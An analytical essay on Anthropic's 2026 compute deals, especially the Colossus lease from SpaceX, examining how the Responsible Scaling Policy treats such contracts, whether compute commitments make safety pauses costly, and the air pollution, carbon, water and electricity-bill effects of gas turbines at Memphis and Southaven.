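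The broad reading is much more convincing for any site where Claude will run than for a contract to buy land or generators, which gives nobody access to a model. But the officer also interprets the policy, so the officer's reading prevails. Anthropic does not promise to publish the result of a contract review, or even to say that one took place.

If the officer does review a lease, weak security would be an obvious ground for objection. The officer could also object to a term that obliged Anthropic to keep training through a pause, or to one that prevented the comprehensive logging it plans for its AI development work. Secrecy clauses could also be a problem, because Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports to honour contracts with third parties. A badly drafted lease could therefore reduce what the public learns about its models.

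If the lease was for a site with dirty gas turbines, the officer would find that the exhaust didn't violate the policy. An employee's report that the lease was a breach would fail for the same reason. However, the officer and the chief executive can together propose changes to the policy. The board could then approve a clause on pollution, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the clause could be enforced in later reviews.

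### How Anthropic says it chooses sites

Anthropic has stated some criteria for where it will add computing power, though outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, which announced the Colossus lease, Anthropic says that when it expands abroad, it will work with democratic countries whose laws and regulations support investments on this scale. The supply chain for its hardware, networking and facilities must also be secure there.

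These criteria protect Anthropic and its models. A democracy is less likely to seize a data centre or demand a copy of the weights, and a secure supply chain reduces the risk of tampering and interruption. The company does not mention air quality, carbon, water, noise, the source of the electricity, the supplier's record with regulators, or how close people live to the site. A country could meet both criteria while letting operators run unfiltered turbines next to a school. The preference for laws that support large investments could even lead the company to choose places that issue permits quickly, although a country can have both fast permitting and strict pollution limits.

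Democracy gives neighbours some protection because they can vote, sue, and talk to journalists, none of which is safe in a dictatorship. But people use these remedies against a project once they know about it, and the remedies do not commit Anthropic to choosing a cleaner project.

In the same announcement, Anthropic repeats a promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its US data centres cause, and says it is looking for ways to extend this to other countries. So it accepts some responsibility for harm to third parties. But it presents covering these increases as something it will do after choosing a site, rather than as a reason to choose one site over another.

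### Can a developer still afford to pause?

Compute procurement could also weaken a safety framework. A developer that stops training may still have to pay for the computers it has booked, and a large enough bill would give it a reason to continue when its own policy calls for a halt. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a similar argument in July 2024, which Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced returns.

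Anthropic's commitments are certainly large. Its announcement of the Colossus lease lists these:

| Partner | Size | Timing given |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | All of Colossus 1: over 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips | Within a month |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | Starts in 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | None |
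| Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | None |

The announcement does not give the terms that would determine the cost of a pause, such as the length of each contract, any minimum payment and the right to cancel. If the $30 billion of Microsoft capacity were spread evenly over five years and Anthropic had to pay for it whether or not it was used, each idle month would cost $500 million. A pause would cost much less if Anthropic could defer the payments or pass the capacity on to someone else.

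A developer that pauses training need not leave its chips idle, because many of them can serve users instead. Anthropic said that the Colossus capacity would directly benefit its paying subscribers. Withdrawing a model from the public would be harder to afford, because it would cut off the income that pays for the contracts. Developers may also be able to rent out spare capacity, as SpaceX did when it rented an entire data centre to a competitor of its own AI business.

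People at Anthropic have described the pressure differently. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both remarks are about losing ground to rivals, which would worry a developer even if its computing were free.

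Companies that own their data centres have also bent their safety rules. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test, then a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Pressure from a data-centre landlord is very unlikely to have been the cause, although an idle data centre is expensive for its owner too. Compute contracts probably add to the pressure not to pause, but the public evidence doesn't show that they are its main source.

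A developer could reduce that pressure when it negotiates, for example by asking for the right to postpone payments during a safety pause. Version 2.2 included a related step. Anthropic promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses, but it made no such promise about the suppliers it would have to pay.

The current policy requires a delay in fewer circumstances, including when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also requires a delay when all competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe, and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing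 models. The looser wording also lets a company count its compute bill as a reason not to pause. Under a fixed rule, the bill instead gives it a motive to misjudge its test results.

Anthropic had these contracts when it stopped some of its reinforcement learning while it built better monitoring, a pause it reported in August 2026. Most of the work had resumed by then, though some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better monitor. The pause is weak evidence about whether Anthropic could afford a long halt to all training, because it was partial and the company could presumably use the chips for other work in the meantime.

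## What harm does supplying compute do to outsiders?

Safety frameworks leave these harms out, which matters less where the harms are small, as some are at some sites. The most detailed evidence is about air pollution at two places near Memphis, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought in gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Colossus 1, xAI's data center in south Memphis, opened in 2024 with more than 30 turbines, each the size of a tractor-trailer. Wittenberg's *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (2026) reports that they ran for nearly a year without pollution controls. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, counted 35 turbines there with a capacity of 422 megawatts (*New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number...*). Floodlight's *A different set of rules*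 (2026) reports that the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines that July.

By then xAI was building Colossus 2, which gets most of its power from a site in Southaven, Mississippi, a mile south of the Tennessee border. The first turbines arrived there in August 2025. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in a lawsuit over whether the turbines needed permits, counted 27 early in 2026, with a total capacity of 495 megawatts. In July, Reuters obtained emails between xAI's consultants and the state that listed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, at least 57 of them in Mississippi. State regulators counted 69 that month, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* (Gaffney, 2026).

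An installed turbine pollutes only when it runs. Using the operator's records for June 2026, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 52 of the 59 turbines on their list ran at some point that month, and that the fleet as a whole ran for about half the hours. Their paper, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

### What they could emit and what they probably did

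Regulators often begin with a plant's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release under its physical and legal limits. If no permit restricts a turbine's hours, they assume it runs at full capacity all year.

Reuters made a slightly more moderate assumption, that the turbines would run continuously at 80% of capacity. Using manufacturers' emissions data for 30 of the Southaven turbines, it calculated that they would release nearly 2,500 short tons of NOx a year, along with 4,000 of carbon monoxide and 22 of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. A plant generally needs a federal permit if it could emit more than 100 short tons a year of a pollutant such as NOx, and these 30 turbines could emit nearly 25 times that amount. An air-quality researcher told Reuters that the NOx figure would put Southaven among the 25 gas plants with the highest NOx emissions in the country. That comparison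 is a little unfair to xAI, because it sets Southaven's potential emissions against the other plants' actual emissions.

Qiang and colleagues estimated actual emissions by multiplying each turbine's capacity and running time by an emission rate for its model. They arrived at about 216 kilograms of NOx an hour between April and July 2026, or 1,900 tonnes (2,100 short tons) a year. Their estimate for the whole fleet is lower than Reuters' for 30 turbines, mostly because so many turbines stood idle. The hourly figure ranges from 162 to 269 kilograms, depending on how hard the researchers assumed each turbine was working. Nobody publishes continuous measurements from the exhaust stacks.

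The same gap between potential and actual emissions affects backup generators, which data centres keep for power cuts. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) puts the yearly health cost of those in Virginia at $220–300 million if they emit a tenth of what their permits allow. The cost would be $2.2–3.0 billion if they emitted everything the permits allow, but that would take a very long blackout, so the larger figure does not represent the harm they usually do in a year.

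### What satellites and monitors have measured

Satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the gases that make up NOx, in the whole column of air below them. Qiang and colleagues took the average column within 5 kilometres of the Southaven turbines and subtracted the average over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away, so that regional weather would mostly cancel out. They compared each hourly scan from April to July 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in the previous two years. The difference between the two areas had grown by about 50% of the site's earlier NO2 level (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 74%). The increase in August and September was more than twice as large. The researchers also used a second satellite to compare 656 urban locations in the United States, and Southaven's change stood out the most against its own history.

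The turbines are very likely the cause. The extra NO2 trailed downwind of them, built up when the wind was weak, and increased as xAI added turbines without the best pollution controls. Construction was already under way at the site in mid-2025, but NO2 did not rise until the turbines came. Two other gas plants nearby would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the increase.

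About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found a marked increase in NO2. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, 76% are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. It is less certain how much more NO2 they breathe, because the satellites measure the total NO2 in a column of air, not the concentration at ground level. The nearest official NO2 monitor is 25 kilometres away and has no reported data for the first five months of 2026. The satellite data therefore can't show whether NO2 levels in these neighbourhoods exceed the national limit.

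The evidence from Colossus 1 is weaker, and some of it favours xAI. Chunrong Jia, a professor of environmental health at the University of Memphis, modelled how exhaust from the turbines would spread. In the model, NO2, carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide stayed below national standards in two neighbourhoods, 2.5 and 6.8 miles away. Fine particles rose by only about 1%, though from an already high level. The Mainstream (2025) reports that satellite data and two days of air monitoring in June 2025 agreed with the model. However, Jia's result depends on xAI's description of its own turbines (The Daily Memphian, *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*). Two days is also a very short monitoring period, because pollution levels vary with the wind.

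*We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports a comparison of satellite readings from before and after June 2024, which University of Tennessee researchers made at TIME's request. Peak NO2 near the data centre rose by 79%, but average NO2 in the area rose by only 3%. One still day can produce a high peak, so the average is a better guide to what people breathe over a year, and ordinary variation in the weather could explain a 3% change. Qiang and colleagues also tested Colossus 1, using data from autumn 2024. They found a small increase with a confidence interval that extended down to zero, and they could not separate it from changes at a power plant next door.

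Jia may well be right that the Memphis turbines made little difference to the air in those neighbourhoods in 2025. That conclusion does not extend to Southaven, which by July 2026 had four times as much capacity and showed a clear signal in satellite data.

Gaffney describes a constant drone in the Southaven neighbourhood of Colonial Hills, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, and says a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. One couple's children say the noise keeps them awake. Noise may be the harm that residents notice most, but none of the health estimates includes it.

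### Have the turbines put people in hospital?

South Memphis already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma when Wittenberg (2025) reported on the turbines at Colossus 1 in *How come I can't breathe?*. Reuters also found high asthma rates around Southaven, where the estimated rate was above the county's in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the turbines.

The district's high rates of asthma are a good reason not to put a power plant there, since exhaust is worse for people whose lungs are already damaged. But the rates were high before the turbines were installed, so they are not evidence that the turbines have sent anyone to hospital.

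To test for a link, a researcher would need admissions from before and after the turbines started, and from similar neighbourhoods without turbines, because flu, heat and wildfire smoke also send people to emergency rooms. None of the air-quality studies of the two sites includes such a comparison, so any claim that admissions have risen because of xAI is a guess. There could still be an effect, since NO2 is associated with childhood asthma and about 30,000 children live in the area of marked increase at Southaven.

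### From tonnes of NOx to a yearly health cost

Economists estimate health damage without hospital records by predicting it from emissions. Qiang and colleagues applied three peer-reviewed models of this kind to Southaven.

The fleet emits about 1,900 tonnes of NOx a year. In the atmosphere, some of it turns into particulate nitrate, a kind of fine particle. A model called InMAP estimates how much this adds to the particles in each part of the country. The next step uses a long-running study of American adults, in which the death rate was 6% higher for every 10 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. For small increases, that gives

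extra deaths per year = people aged 30 and over × their yearly death rate × 0.0058 × extra micrograms per cubic metre

In a county with 100,000 people in that age group, of whom 1,300 die in a normal year, an extra hundredth of a microgram would cause 0.08 deaths a year, or one every 13 years. Doctors could not notice an effect that small, but the model adds it up over a very large population, and the total for the fleet is 4.4 deaths a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) values each death avoided at $11.3 million in 2019 dollars, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. That puts the yearly cost at about $49 million, or $26,000 for each tonne of NOx.

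Other models give quite different answers. The cost per tonne in this table comes from dividing each total by the same 1,900 tonnes.

| Method | Deaths per year | Yearly cost | Cost per tonne of NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASIUR | 1.5 | $17 million | $9,000 |
| InMAP, main estimate | 4.4 | $49 million | $26,000 |
| AP4, exhaust released at ground level | 6.0 | $68 million | $36,000 |
| InMAP, with a newer study of mortality | 8.5 | $96 million | $51,000 |

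The estimated harm is about $17 million to $68 million a year across the three models, and more if the newer mortality study is right. These estimates probably understate the total because they leave out ozone, asthma caused by NO2, and particles emitted directly by the turbines. They also apply only to this location, since a tonne of NOx does less harm where fewer people live downwind.

Most of the people who die from the particles live too far from the turbines to hear them or to breathe the most NO2. In InMAP modelling, only half of the deaths occur within 150 kilometres. About 18% are in Mississippi, which authorised the turbines, 35% are in Tennessee, and the rest are in other states.

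Most of this harm was avoidable. Fourteen of the Southaven turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. The others produce about 98% of the fleet's NOx, and fitting SCR to them would prevent 88% of the estimated deaths. On a new turbine used for 30 years, SCR costs about $13,000 to $14,000 per tonne of NOx removed, which is less than the damage prevented by InMAP's estimate but more than the damage prevented by EASIUR's. Over a stay of one or two years, SCR costs several times as much as the damage it prevents, even by InMAP's estimate, because the equipment is expensive to install. A company that considers only a short stay will conclude that SCR isn't worthwhile, even though the turbine may run elsewhere for decades.

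### Would grid power have been cleaner?

If xAI had waited for a grid connection, other power plants would have burned fuel to supply it, though critics of on-site gas tend to compare it with no pollution at all. Per megawatt-hour delivered, the Southaven fleet's NOx does about 3.6 times as much health damage as the grid's. But coal plants still supply part of the region's electricity, and they also emit sulphur dioxide and fine particles. When Qiang and colleagues included those pollutants, total damage was about the same from either source in InMAP's main estimate and lower from the turbines in AP4's.

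This is the best argument that people overstate the harm of on-site turbines. It holds for the national death toll but not for Colonial Hills, where residents would have avoided both the noise and the NO2 if the power had come from the grid. It also doesn't justify leaving off SCR, since in every model a fleet with SCR on every turbine would do less damage than the grid.

The permanent plant that xAI is building at Southaven will have SCR on its turbines. Its permit limits them to about 364 tonnes of NOx a year, less than a fifth of what the temporary fleet emits. At InMAP's $26,000 per tonne, those emissions would cause about $9 million of health damage a year. A study of the same 41 turbines publicised by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which is suing xAI, put the health damage in the tens of millions of dollars. The two figures may be compatible, because the lower one covers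 only NOx.

### How much carbon will Anthropic's computing emit?

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues at Harvard estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres caused 28.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in the year to April 2025, about as much as Denmark. The Los Angeles Times' *Magnitude of U.S. data center pollution estimated as climate talks address AI* (2026) reports that this is two to three times what earlier studies found. Because companies disclose so little, the researchers had to model the data centres' electricity use, which they put at 82 terawatt-hours. Common Dreams' *Red Flag* gives their range as 68 to 99 terawatt-hours and notes that they left out off-grid plants such as xAI's.

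A November 2026 estimate for a single company was higher than that national figure. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) projects that Anthropic's computing will emit 17 to 38 million tonnes in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. The group started with the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic had contracted by October, matched 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites, and worked out which power plants would supply each site. On-site gas accounts for about a quarter of the power. The range is wide because it is uncertain how hard the machines will run and how much cooling they will need.

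At the group's figure of a little over 1,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the middle estimate implies that Anthropic will use about 67 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 7.6 gigawatts around the clock. This assumes that Anthropic receives the computing on schedule and keeps it busy. Late construction would lower the figure, while any site among the 15 gigawatts that the group could not identify would raise it.

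For comparison, Xiao and colleagues estimated in *Nature Sustainability* that all the AI servers in the United States would add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year between 2024 and 2030, according to Black Engineer's *The cost of deploying AI servers across the United States*. Either the industry has grown much faster than they expected, or the newer estimate is too high, or both.

### Which power plants should count?

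The Better Data Center Project assumes that no existing wind or solar power on the grid goes to Anthropic. It attributes 87% of the company's power in 2028 to gas and 11% to coal. There is a sensible reason for this assumption, though it will seem unfair to readers who know that the grid has plenty of clean power.

Suppose a grid supplies 10 gigawatts, 4 from nuclear and wind and 6 from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The grid emits 2,400 tonnes an hour. Then somebody connects a 1-gigawatt data centre. The reactors and wind turbines are already producing all they can, so the gas plants increase their output to 7 gigawatts, and emissions rise to 2,800 tonnes an hour.

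The grid-average method spreads emissions evenly over all the electricity used, so the data centre's share is 1/11 of 2,800 tonnes, or about 255 tonnes. The marginal method counts the emissions the data centre added, which are the 400 tonnes from plants that ramped up to serve it. The average method assigns the other 145 tonnes to homes and shops whose electricity use didn't change.

The marginal method has problems too. If every customer used it, the total would be 4,400 tonnes an hour, far more than the grid emits. If a hospital closed, a gas plant would also ramp down, so one could equally call the hospital's demand marginal. Over several years, new demand also changes which plants companies build. If a data centre's demand leads a utility to build a solar farm, attributing only gas emissions to the data centre is wrong. The Better Data Center Project says that its assumption applies to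 the short term and to customers who haven't paid for new renewable power. It knows of no commitment by Anthropic to pay for such power in the United States, though it lists some in Norway and Canada.

The average method is better for dividing last year's emissions among companies because the shares add up to the total. A developer deciding whether to sign a contract for a new site should want to know what the contract will change, and the marginal method comes closer to measuring that.

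Marginal emissions also vary by location. In *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, Cote and Sun (2025) use a model of the western grid with 1,493 points to study the extra emissions from one more unit of demand at a particular point. They think this could avoid several faults of ordinary carbon accounting, including double counting and credit for clean power that the grid could not have delivered. WattTime similarly points out that a computing job in the wrong place at the wrong time could cause a plant in Wyoming to burn coal.

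### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

The Better Data Center Project says that Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed the combined 2025 emissions from electricity purchased by Google, Microsoft and Meta (their Scope 2 emissions). The group used location-based figures, which companies calculate from the local grid's average emissions without subtracting any renewable energy they have bought. The three companies' figures total 32.9 million tonnes, so Anthropic would exceed that total only if its emissions were in the upper part of the estimated range.

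The comparison mixes different years and methods. Recalculating Anthropic's middle estimate with the US grid average of 767 pounds per megawatt-hour removes most of the difference in method.

| Company | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2025 | Average of local grids |
| Microsoft | 12 | 2025 | Average of local grids |
| Meta | 5.9 | 2025 | Average of local grids |
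| Anthropic, as published | 32 | 2028, projected | Marginal plants and on-site gas |
| Anthropic, recalculated | 23 | 2028, projected | Average of US grid |

The recalculated figure is too low, because emissions from on-site turbines don't depend on the grid average and because most of Anthropic's sites are on dirtier grids than average. A fair figure would be between 23 and 32 million tonnes. That is more than any of the other three emitted in 2025, but they are growing quickly too. The table may also count some emissions twice, since Anthropic runs Claude on Google's and Microsoft's machines.

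Nobody can make the comparison for 2025 itself, because Anthropic publishes no figures for its energy use or emissions. Joshi (2026) complains about this in *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all*, noting that Google, Microsoft and Meta do publish theirs.

Changemakr's *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions* describes a tracker that compares companies by how clean their power is rather than how much they use. A score of 100 would mean that a company used only the world's cleanest grids. Amazon scores 68, Microsoft 64, Google and Meta 61, Anthropic 59, OpenAI 56, Oracle 51 and xAI 6. By this measure, Anthropic's power is only slightly dirtier than Google's, and its projected emissions are large mainly because it plans to use so much power.

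Estimates for single sites also need caution. Joshi estimates that Colossus 2's carbon footprint rose from 3.1 to about 5.1 million tonnes a year when xAI added turbines in the spring of 2026. Qiang and colleagues estimate how much fuel the turbines burned in June, and a year at that rate would produce roughly 2.8 to 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Joshi's figure is too high for the way xAI ran the turbines in June, but it could still prove right if xAI runs them harder.

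National emissions will almost certainly rise for a few years. Haley and Walter, in *U.S. Data Center Emissions Through 2040*, expect an increase of 50% to 110% over four years, because data centres are coming online faster than the clean power to supply them. Ranges this wide are typical of the field. The National Academies' workshop report *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty to data centres' poor reporting of their energy use, which forces modellers to rely on assumptions.

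### Electricity bills

A new data centre can raise other people's electricity bills. The utility may build lines and substations for it and recover the cost from all its customers. The extra demand may also require more expensive power plants, which raises the price for everyone on the grid. Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $500 million on a connection and recovers the money over 20 years. If the data centre contributes nothing, each customer pays an extra $25 a year, before interest.

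A new data centre can also lower other customers' electricity bills. A utility's existing lines cost about the same to maintain however much power they carry, so a large new customer that pays its share of the upkeep leaves less for everyone else to pay. Whether bills fall depends on what the regulator lets the utility charge the data centre and whether the grid had spare capacity.

The pressure on electricity prices will probably grow. Data centres used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, according to Qiang and colleagues. The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction* reports a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that they could use around 12% by 2028. But a forecast of demand doesn't show how much anyone's bill will rise. The companies' promises to cover price increases don't show this either, because the companies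 made them under political pressure that would exist whether the increases were large or small.

### Water

Xiao and colleagues estimate the water footprint of AI servers in the United States at 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year. A national total is a poor measure of harm, because the harm depends on where and when the water is taken. Taking a cubic metre from a full river does almost no harm, but taking it from a shrinking aquifer in a dry summer may leave a farmer without water. Campaigners tend to have cases like the aquifer in mind, while people who dismiss the water problem tend to think of cases like the river.

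In Memphis the argument is about drinking water. xAI promised a plant that would recycle wastewater for cooling, then delayed it, so Colossus 1 still relies on the city's drinking water when treated wastewater could be used instead. The delay doesn't prove that anyone in Memphis will run short of water.

A developer can often save water by cooling its machines with air instead of evaporation, but this usually takes more electricity. Where water is plentiful and electricity generation is highly polluting, evaporative cooling may do less harm overall.

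### Mining and making the chips

The Harvard and Better Data Center Project estimates cover only electricity. A life-cycle study would also count emissions from making and disposing of the hardware.

Making an AI chip and its share of the server seems unlikely to emit as much carbon dioxide as running them on average US grid power. Colossus 1 has about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, so each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs about 1.4 kilowatts. Over four years, generating that power would emit roughly 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would be a lot to emit in making a few kilograms of hardware, although chip factories do use a great deal of energy. On very clean power, running the chip would emit almost nothing, and manufacturing would cause most of the remaining emissions.

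Carbon emissions are also a poor measure of the harm mining does. A copper mine can poison a river while emitting little carbon dioxide. The people who live beside it are third parties to an AI developer's contracts, like the residents of Southaven, but they are much harder to connect to any one developer because chip makers buy metal that has passed through several refiners and traders, and the same mine also supplies the makers of cars and washing machines.

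### What a different site would change

The choice of site doesn't change the harm from mining, because the developer needs the same chips wherever it puts them. It matters a great deal for noise and NO2, which are local. At Southaven the increase in NO2 fell by half within about 4 kilometres, so a similar fleet in open country would affect far fewer people. Higher bills affect the utility's other customers, and water shortages affect people who share the same river or aquifer. Carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, but the site affects how much is emitted.

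The equipment can matter as much as the location. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, tests of seven on-site turbines with SCR found about 0.02 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with an estimated 0.46 for the Southaven turbines without SCR. Satellites detected no significant increase in NO2 at Abilene between 2024 and 2026, though they could have missed a small one.

Harm from fine particles is the hardest to avoid by generating the power elsewhere. Qiang and colleagues modelled a fleet like Southaven's at other sites where companies plan on-site gas power, some of them more than 100 kilometres from the nearest state border. In the InMAP results, about half of the deaths from the two Ohio sites occurred in other states, as did roughly three-quarters or more of those from the two Texas sites.

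## What happened when Anthropic rented Colossus and bought gas generators?

Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. It had been strictly capping developers' use of Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*. On 6 May it announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre in south Memphis, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for most paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool. In January SpaceX had bought xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, competes with Claude.

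### The terms of the lease

Anthropic did not announce a price, but SpaceX disclosed one two weeks later in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). According to the passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity comes online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title.

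Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about three more months' rent, or $3.75 billion. Most of its other contracts are harder to leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* recounts a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that it could not cancel about 80% of this or would have to pay whether or not it used the computing. A safety pause would therefore be easier to afford at Colossus than at most other sites. The short notice period also gave Anthropic some bargaining power over the turbines, because it could threaten to leave.

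SpaceX can end the deal just as easily. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The passage from SpaceX's filing contains no such condition, but SpaceX hardly needs one with a 90-day exit. Musk said publicly what he expected of Anthropic, but Anthropic did not say what it expected of SpaceX, and its announcement does not mention turbines or air pollution.

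### Which Colossus?

Some of the early criticism described Colossus 1 as it had been a year before. McFoxo (2026) wrote on 18 May, in *Claude prompts will soon directly poison lungs in South Memphis*, that the Colossus cluster was "illegally" worsening the air in South Memphis. But xAI had already removed the unpermitted turbines from Colossus 1, according to IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. It did so only after the Southern Environmental Law Center gave formal notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

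Climate Insiders, a newsletter, says that Colossus 1 was running on 15 permitted turbines when Anthropic signed. The number matches the permit the county issued in July 2025, but the newsletter gives no evidence of its own. Fifteen turbines probably could not have powered the whole site, so the grid presumably supplied the rest. The 35 turbines that campaigners counted in April 2025 averaged 12 megawatts each. Fifteen of that size would supply about 180 megawatts, and Anthropic was renting more than 300.

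On 6 May, Anthropic could have answered its critics by pointing out that the turbines at its new site had permits. On 7 May, Willison told readers that xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2 for its own work. But SpaceX's filing of 20 May described Anthropic's access as being "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", so the answer about permits would no longer have worked. Willison added a correction in June. By November, the Financial Times expected Anthropic's payments to SpaceX to reach $3.1 billion a month by the end of the year, two and a half times the figure in SpaceX's prospectus, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These figures don't show how much of Anthropic's computing happens at each site.

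Colossus 2 is the site with the unpermitted turbines. The NAACP sued over them on 14 April, three weeks before Anthropic's announcement. xAI and Mississippi's regulators argue that the turbines are exempt from permits because they are "mobile" and will stay for less than a year, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*.

The charge that Anthropic was renting a data centre with unpermitted turbines was therefore apparently wrong about Colossus 1 and right about Colossus 2, although whether the turbines need permits is disputed. The evidence of dirtier air is also much stronger at Southaven, and Willison's claim of a link to more hospital admissions is unsupported at both sites. The complaint about the delayed water-recycling plant, which Wittenberg reported on the day of the deal, does apply to Colossus 1.

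Criticism of Anthropic for renting from xAI holds up at both sites. Willison quotes Andy Masley, a writer known for arguing that people exaggerate the harms of data centres, who said, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". In May 2026, xAI's public record included unpermitted turbines at its first site and a lawsuit over more of them at its second. Climate Insiders distinguished carefully between the two sites but still objected that Anthropic was paying the same operator and supporting the same methods.

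Anthropic's rent is large enough to matter. xAI bought $2 billion of mobile gas turbines, according to LB.ua, and Anthropic's payments at the original rate would cover that in less than two months. This does not show that Anthropic's money paid for the turbines. The first ones reached Southaven in August 2025, nine months before the lease, so Anthropic cannot have caused xAI to choose them. It could only have influenced xAI's later decisions, such as whether to add turbines without pollution controls or fit controls to the ones it had.

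### How customers reacted, and Anthropic's reply

Enduring Planet, a climate finance company, publicly stopped using Claude over the lease and moved to Google's Gemini. Climate Insiders respected the decision but kept using Claude, having seen no evidence that Gemini was meaningfully cleaner. Willison's correction in June adds that Google had also bought capacity from xAI, so a customer who leaves Anthropic to avoid paying SpaceX may end up paying SpaceX through Google. The correction gives no size, price or site for Google's purchase, so it doesn't show whether Gemini runs on power from the Southaven turbines.

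If other customers left, the loss did not noticeably slow Anthropic's growth. The number of customers spending at least six figures a year rose twelvefold in the year before its IPO, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy—Itself*.

Anthropic replied in August through a spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the company was engaging with community members and officials in Memphis, including the mayor (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026, *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*). The spokesperson added that Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, to measure its emissions. Talking to neighbours is a reasonable start, but the spokesperson didn't say what, if anything, Anthropic had asked xAI to do about the turbines. The mayor of Memphis also has no authority over the turbines at Southaven, which are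 in Mississippi.

### Did the safety policy apply to the lease?

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to do anything about the exhaust. It did require Anthropic to protect Claude's weights, which was unusually important at Colossus because the building belonged to a direct competitor whose owner had previously mocked the company as "Misanthropic". This raised the same worry about theft by a supplier that Habryka had voiced about the big cloud companies.

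The policy's duty to review "major contracts" probably applied too, because the contract is worth up to $45 billion and involves running Claude on a competitor's machines. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reporting on the lease mentions a review, either in May or when the deal grew to include Colossus 2, though Anthropic may have done one without announcing it.

### What Anthropic told investors about gas

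Anthropic filed its own prospectus publicly on 26 October. In it, the company says that data centres in some regions where it has contracted for computing rely on dedicated on-site gas plants, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*, a Czech report. Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural* (2026) reports that some planned data centres will also depend on on-site turbines. When Anthropic announced a gas-powered site in May, it did not mention gas.

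Anthropic described its dependence on gas mostly as a danger to its own business. Data centres that rely on gas compete for the same fuel and pipelines, so prices may rise. Without a secure supply, Anthropic may have to delay or abandon projects. Bryce, in *Anthropic’s $1.5 Trillion IPO Is Coming. Where’s The Juice?*, considers securing electricity and gas the biggest of the risks, which fill 94 pages of the document.

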